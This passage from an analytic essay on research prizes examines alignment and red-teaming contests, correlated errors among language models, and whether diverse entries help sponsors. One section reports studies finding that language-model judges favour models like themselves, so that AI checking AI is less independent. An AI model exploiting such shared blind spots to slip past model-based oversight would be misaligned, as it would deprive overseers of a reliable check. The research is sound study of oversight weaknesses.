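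Amazon tested both attack and defence in a 2025 contest on the safety of AI systems that write code. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that each team received $250,000 in sponsorship as well as computing credits. Winners received another $250,000 and runners-up another $100,000. The evaluation included the diversity of each team's attacks. This is one of the few contests that directly rewarded variety, although only within each team's work and not across teams.

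Red-teaming contests, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave, can also draw many entries. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner counts more than 600 submissions to an OpenAI contest. In a contest run by Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, the top ten entrants each won between about $2,600 and $9,300.

### New people, or the same ones?

A prize can pay for work that someone would have done anyway. Four of the six winners in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize came from two research organisations that already worked on the subject. Over the four rounds, Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner won or shared eight of the 17 awards and $38,000 of the $60,000 in prize money.

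After the second round, a reader asked why the first prize had gone to a 67-page paper that was already in progress when the contest opened. The reply, evidently from the funder, was that he wanted a world where good alignment research reliably earns money. He argued that if the prize were only for work it had caused, winners would be under pressure to claim they could not have done the work without it.

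The prize does seem to have led some established researchers to publish ideas sooner. Garrabrant finished a draft he had neglected and said that doing so started him writing publicly. Kosoy said that without the contest she would probably have written her winning essay on her research plans much later, or not at all, because she usually published only work with substantial theorems.

The prizes also attracted a few newcomers. Turner developed his first winning idea in his spare time, over five to ten hours a week, while doing research on molecule design. He also developed it for a job or study application and extended it as a course project, so the prize was not his only reason. A reader said that the contest had prompted them to put some effort into alignment. The money mattered less to this person than the impression that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs.

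ELK made it easier for newcomers to take part by explaining one problem in detail. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that proposals from Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charitable foundation, would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on the Center's board. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, but said he was not excited about his proposals as real progress on alignment. A prize that a capable newcomer can win with 30 hours of work may be good for finding potential researchers, even if it rarely produces a solution.

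SafeBench rewarded at least some work that had already succeeded elsewhere. Under the rules in the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes*, existing papers were eligible if they had been published after the contest opened. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition* says that its benchmark, built with ETH Zurich, had already appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. Cybench, which came from two Stanford research groups, also won a first prize, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. These teams may have known about the prize when they chose their projects, but they also had ordinary academic reasons to do the work.

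Readers of the AI Alignment Prize announcements disagreed about what a sponsor should do. One argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research, and that talented newcomers need more than a year to match them. On this view, early prizes will go to established researchers, and a sponsor should promise to keep paying for years so that others have a reason to catch up. If this is right, the organisers ended the prize too early.

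After reading the comments, one of the organisers concluded instead that beginners needed small, regular rewards rather than a high-stakes contest, and that money might do more good if it paid for studying and mentoring. Others replied that the field had too few experienced researchers to act as mentors, and that money would not quickly fix this.

Another reader proposed two prizes. One would honour the best work and bring prestige to the field. The other would stay open all year and pay for any work above a certain standard, minus any salary or grant the winner had already received for it. The deduction would direct more money to people without other support, but it would give established researchers less reason to enter.

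Grants can also attract a mix of people and methods. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funded 60 projects in its first round of alignment grants and sought ideas from many disciplines.

### Did the larger prizes do better?

These cases don't show the effect of prize size on its own, because no organiser randomly assigned different prize amounts to similar problems, and the contests also differ in almost every other way.

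| Contest | Money offered | Entries | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal | 197 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | up to $250,000 | 99 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | up to $100,000 | 118 | 12 awards of $1,000 to $16,000 |
| SafeBench | $250,000 | nearly 100 | $250,000 |

All four drew many more entries than any round of the AI Alignment Prize, which planned to pay no more than $10,000 at a time. But interest in AI safety grew greatly between 2018 and 2022, so they might have drawn more entries even with prizes of the same size. In the table, the AI Alignment Awards advertised less prize money than the Inverse Scaling Prize or SafeBench and drew slightly more entries. An entrant could write a proposal about shutdown in a few days, while a good benchmark may take a team several months.

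The AI Cyber Challenge shows the same problem on a larger scale. Its first prize was 200 times the largest ELK award, but it had far fewer semifinalists than ELK had proposals. In the free-entry model, the number of entrants depends on the prize divided by the cost of taking part, and building a system that repairs software automatically costs far more than writing a proposal.

The advertised amount is also a poor guide to what entrants could expect. The AI Alignment Prize paid three times its planned amount in the first round, while the Inverse Scaling Prize paid about a fifth of its maximum. Delaying payment also reduces a prize's value. Delaney suggests that a sponsor whose investments are growing quickly can benefit by paying later. A reader replied that this works only if entrants expect lower returns than the sponsor. If everyone can double their money in a year, a £2 million prize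 paid next year is worth only £1 million to an entrant today.

Rethink Priorities considered far larger prizes, of up to $1 billion. As a rough guide, it used the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. It guessed that mathematicians had spent 7 million hours on those problems over about 20 years, and that a reasonably successful alignment prize might attract one fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. At that level, a $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 per hour of research, and a $100 million prize about $570.

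The author spent about 16 hours on the study and described its figures as very rough. The figures are based on the assumption that a prize ten times larger would attract no more work. The author thought this plausible because good publicity, respected judges and a well-chosen question might matter more than the extra money. A colleague doubted that money was the right incentive, since the people it motivates most may not be the best researchers, and established computer scientists already earn good salaries.

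The same study suggests that several $10 million contests might do better than one $100 million contest. Separate contests could appeal to mathematicians, philosophers, theorists and people who run machine-learning experiments, who probably would not all respond to the same question. The sponsor would get some variety from its choice of problems, even if the entrants to each contest used similar methods.

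## What does convergence cost, and when does it help?

When entrants converge, promising approaches may go untried. If people use several of the resulting systems together, those systems may fail on the same cases. And if the contest's score has a flaw, many entrants may exploit it at once. But a field that concentrates on one good method can improve it quickly.

### Approaches that nobody tries

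In the best-of-many calculation, a hundred entries with a correlation of 0.75 were worth about as much as six independent ones. A real sponsor can't calculate this loss, because nobody knows how well an untried approach would have done. For instance, few people kept developing hand-designed image features after 2012, so their limits are unknown.

Even when someone tries an unusual approach, a single score can hide its value. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) describes TrackML, a 2018 contest in which 656 participants tried to reconstruct the paths of particles from the points where they crossed a detector. The program that finished 100th was the only one good at finding rare tracks that start far from the centre, but this did little for its score because most tracks start near the centre. The organisers noticed this strength more or less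 by accident when they analysed the entries afterwards. A sponsor who cares about rare cases could test all the entries on them before discarding the losers.

### Mistakes that coincide

Suppose three systems are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of cases, and a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If their errors coincide completely, both figures are 10%, so adding the second and third systems doesn't reduce errors.

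A small overlap in errors can make joint failure much more common. If three systems each get 10% of cases wrong, including 2% that all three get wrong, and their other errors are independent, they all fail together about 2% of the time. Only a fifth of each system's errors are shared, but the joint failure rate is about 20 times the 0.1% expected if all their errors were independent.

Correlated errors are mistakes that different systems make on the same cases more often than they would by chance. They matter little to a sponsor who uses only the winning entry, but much more to one who combines several entries or uses one to check another.

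Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if they guessed among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
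| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But accurate models from different companies also made similar mistakes. In the researchers' statistical model of the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree about 60% of the time, and about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

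Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to correct. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

### Models that judge and teach one another

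A sponsor with thousands of entries might use a language model to judge them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether such judges favour models similar to themselves. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every answer, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-choice questions right and are completely confident in every answer. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so c_exp is 0.52. If the two models actually agree on 76% of questions, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5.

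Nine models judged written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for every judge. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

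Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key. Less accurate models scored too high because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the key, and more accurate models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong where the key was mistaken. A contest judged this way could penalise the more accurate entries that the sponsor wants.

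Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another, because a model can't correct mistakes it shares with the one it is teaching. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained for the task. The larger models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from 75.1%, and ended above that of their teachers. They gained most on tasks where teacher and student had started with different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the initial gap in accuracy.

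In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. As AI errors become harder to spot, people may rely more on AI to check AI, and this is when the checks would be least independent. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover today's leading models. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown correlations but not causes. To show that similarity itself biases a judge, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

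### When accuracy matters more than variety

Correlated systems can still be the better choice if they are more accurate. Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate a job market in which firms ranked applicants with language models. With 20 firms using a variety of models and each interviewing its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job.

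The researchers then let each firm hire one person and compared the results with human ratings of the applicants. Firms did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random. Among firms using language models, results were worst when they all used the same one. For these employers, greater accuracy made up for some loss of variety but not for a complete loss of it.

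### Do similar entries fall together?

In a machine-learning contest, entrants who make the same mistakes can all score lower on the private leaderboard than on the public one. Burtch compared the size of this drop in 129 Kaggle contests with the similarity of entrants' published code, using the measures of wording and approach described earlier. He measured the drop only among teams that had published no code, so that the two measurements came from different teams.

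Severe collective drops were about twice as common in contests with the most similar entries. But a typical contest with similar entries did not do significantly worse than a typical contest with varied ones.

Burtch reports an association and doesn't claim that similarity caused the drops. Most of the differences in similarity came from the contests' tasks. For example, a problem with very little data might have both one obvious method and an unreliable public score. Similarity of approach predicted larger drops somewhat more clearly than similarity of wording did, but the two were too closely related to separate their effects.

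*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, an earlier study by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, is more reassuring. It examined 120 Kaggle classification contests and found little or no sign of adaptive overfitting, the tuning to public scores that private leaderboards are meant to expose. Even among the highest-scoring entries, the effect was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy.

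Most of the exceptions had unusual data. One contest used brain recordings from seven people and split them between the public and private tests by person instead of at random. Another had only 400 public test cases and 100 private ones.

ImageNet has also held up well despite years of reuse of its test set. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that models kept nearly the same ranking on newly collected test data, a result it describes as deeply surprising.

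*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation, which is that the models are alike. Each new model is another chance to get a high score by luck. But a model that gets nearly the same photographs right as an earlier one will have nearly the same luck, so testing it adds little risk of a lucky high score.

Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of photographs, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. By a standard calculation, researchers can test about 257,000 models on 50,000 photographs with at least a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the truth. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Both figures assume that researchers choose the models without looking at earlier scores, but Mania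 and colleagues prove that similarity can also help when researchers do look.

### How both findings can hold

Similarity among entries can make a contest less vulnerable to one kind of misleading score but more vulnerable to another. The best-of-many formula shows how when it is applied to luck on the public test instead of quality. Suppose 100 equally good entries each have a public score with a random error, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the private test is large enough to measure them accurately.

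| | Independent luck | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected drop for the public leader | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |
| Chance that the average entry drops by more than 1 point | almost zero | about 12% |

If a hundred entries each have independent luck, the leader is probably the luckiest of them, but good and bad luck nearly cancel out across the field. When similar entries share their luck, none can get far ahead of the others by chance, but all of them may be overrated together. Similarity therefore makes the public ranking more reliable and the general level of the scores less reliable.

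This would fit Burtch's result that similarity made no difference to the typical contest but was associated with more severe drops in the worst ones. If luck were the whole explanation, though, similar entries should also rise together more often.

Shared methods can also fail together for reasons other than luck. If the private data differ from the public data, a method that depends on a feature of the public data will fail for everyone who uses it. Roelofs and colleagues were studying overfitting from repeated testing, so they treated contests with mismatched data as special cases. Burtch measured drops from any cause, so his severe cases could include such contests. The two studies also cover different periods and different selections of contests.

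A collective drop is worse for a sponsor than a drop by the leader alone. If only the leader drops, the runner-up may still be good, but if everyone used the same method, the sponsor may have no good entry left.

### A perfect score that meant little

A private leaderboard can reveal overfitting, but not a flaw that also affects the private data. In 2015 physicists from the LHCb experiment at the Large Hadron Collider ran a Kaggle contest called "Flavour of Physics", in which 673 teams competed for $15,000 on the main leaderboard. The teams' programs had to recognise a tau particle decaying into three muons, a process that the standard theory of particle physics forbids.

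Nobody had observed this decay, so the organisers had to simulate examples of it. They mixed these with real measurements of other events. A program could therefore do well by telling simulated data from real data, without learning much about the decay.

The organisers anticipated this and added two checks. A program had to behave similarly on real and simulated examples of a different, well-known decay. Its output also had to be nearly independent of the particle's mass, because a program that used the mass could create a false signal.

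The top teams passed both checks while still exploiting the data, and reached a perfect score of 1.0. The hidden final test used the same mixture of simulated and real events, so it did not expose the problem. Once such a score was possible, an entrant who stuck to sound physics could no longer win the main prize, so the rules rewarded teams for converging on the flaw whether or not they copied each other.

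The organisers had also set up a separate physics prize for the models that LHCb members judged most useful. They examined the top 20 entrants' solutions and found several that avoided the problem. The prize went to two people:

- Vicens Gaitan added a few simulated examples of the well-known decay to his training data and labelled them as background, so his program couldn't succeed just by spotting simulations.
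- Alexander Rakhlin trained a second neural network to adjust the output of his first one until it passed the checks, with very little loss of accuracy and limits on how far it could stray from the original.

Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin credit the extra prize with encouraging physically sound solutions. It required some expert time from the sponsor, and it worked partly because the judges knew what a useless solution would look like. But the judges used the flawed score to find candidates, so they may have missed good entries ranked below the top 20.

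### What a common method makes easier

TrackML shows how reuse can speed up progress. The organisers supplied a simple starting program that scored about 22%. After roughly a month, participants published improved versions that scored above 50%, and many teams' scores soon clustered between 50% and 60%. One entrant finished ninth by refining the same basic method. The leaders, however, used other approaches and passed 90% only in the last days.

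A second phase rewarded speed as well as accuracy. Only seven participants scored above zero, but the top three all exceeded 90% accuracy. The winner's program took about half a second per collision, while the organisers' target was about 10 seconds. Two of the top three built on their own work from the first phase, and the third started from the first-phase winner's program. By then, a few people improving methods that already worked were more useful than many people looking for new ones. In the TopCoder experiment, too, the group that shared code throughout produced the best program.

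A shared tool can be worth more than a winning entry. In a 2014 Kaggle contest on data about the Higgs boson, Tianqi Chen and Bing Xu finished 45th, but the jury gave them a special prize because they had released their tool XGBoost early in the contest and helped others use it. Many participants adopted it, including some in the top ten, and physicists later used it in their own research. The prize money was probably well spent, even though XGBoost made the entries more alike.

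Similar methods are also easier to compare. If two programs differ in only one step, a difference in their scores shows the effect of that step. The comparison is also more precise, because most of the random variation cancels out. If two models of nearly equal accuracy have the 85% similarity that Mania and colleagues measured, a gap of about 0.34 percentage points on ImageNet's 50,000 photographs would be statistically significant. The gap would have to be about 0.54 points if the models were independent, with 62% similarity.

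Researchers can compare very different programs if they test them on the same data, so none of this requires everyone to use the same method. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin note that before such contests, physicists often had to compare algorithms that had been tested on different datasets, so they couldn't tell whether the algorithm with the better results had just had an easier task.

### Paying for what others have missed

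A sponsor could also build a single system from many entries and pay people for what they add to it. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (*Diversified Ensembling*, 2024) tested this with 139 students in a university course on fairness in algorithms. Teams predicted incomes from US census data.

Every team could improve a joint model. It submitted a rule that picked out a group of people, such as women over 60, and a program that predicted their incomes. The platform accepted the submission if

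w × (old error for the group − new error for the group) > α

where w is the group's share of the population and α is the smallest improvement worth accepting. The joint model then used the new program for that group. If this made predictions worse for a group that somebody had improved earlier, the platform restored the better version for that group.

Teams earned points in proportion to how much they reduced the joint model's overall error. For example, if a team reduced the error by 200 for a group that made up 5% of the population, the overall error fell by 10. A second team that found the same improvement earned nothing, because the joint model already included it.

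In the two-approach game, entrants chose the same approach because they could expect a good share of the prize even when their rivals also succeeded with it. This rule removes most of that reward for duplication. The sponsor also doesn't need to know in advance which groups or methods entrants are neglecting.

By the end, 11 teams had contributed about 20 accepted improvements, and the joint model had a lower error than any team's own model. Its error was 17,010.49, only about 0.01% below the best team's 17,012.32. The comparison also favoured the joint model because it began as a fairly accurate program written by the course staff, while the teams' own models began with little more than a guess at the average income.

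The rule seems to have encouraged teams to divide up the problem in different ways, with some concentrating on education or disability, for example. But a majority often chose groups by race, sex or age, and when teams used sex to define a group, they chose women 96% of the time. The students explained that discrimination might affect these groups' pay. That is a natural idea after a course on fairness, which suggests that shared training can produce convergence even when the rules reward difference.

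One team did well without specialising. It always submitted programs for the whole population, as in an ordinary contest, and its own model finished fifth. Improvements became harder to find as the joint model got better, and one early team made the first seven improvements. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying more for later improvements to keep people working. With real money at stake, that could also tempt teams to hold back a good idea until the payment for it rose.

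The experiment involved one class, one fairly easy problem and no cash prizes, so it shows that the system can work but not how much a sponsor would gain. The system rewards teams for improving the model for different groups, which they could all do with the same method. That may be enough for a sponsor worried about shared mistakes, because the joint model improves wherever somebody finds a weakness. A sponsor who wants new methods would need to give entrants another reason to try them.
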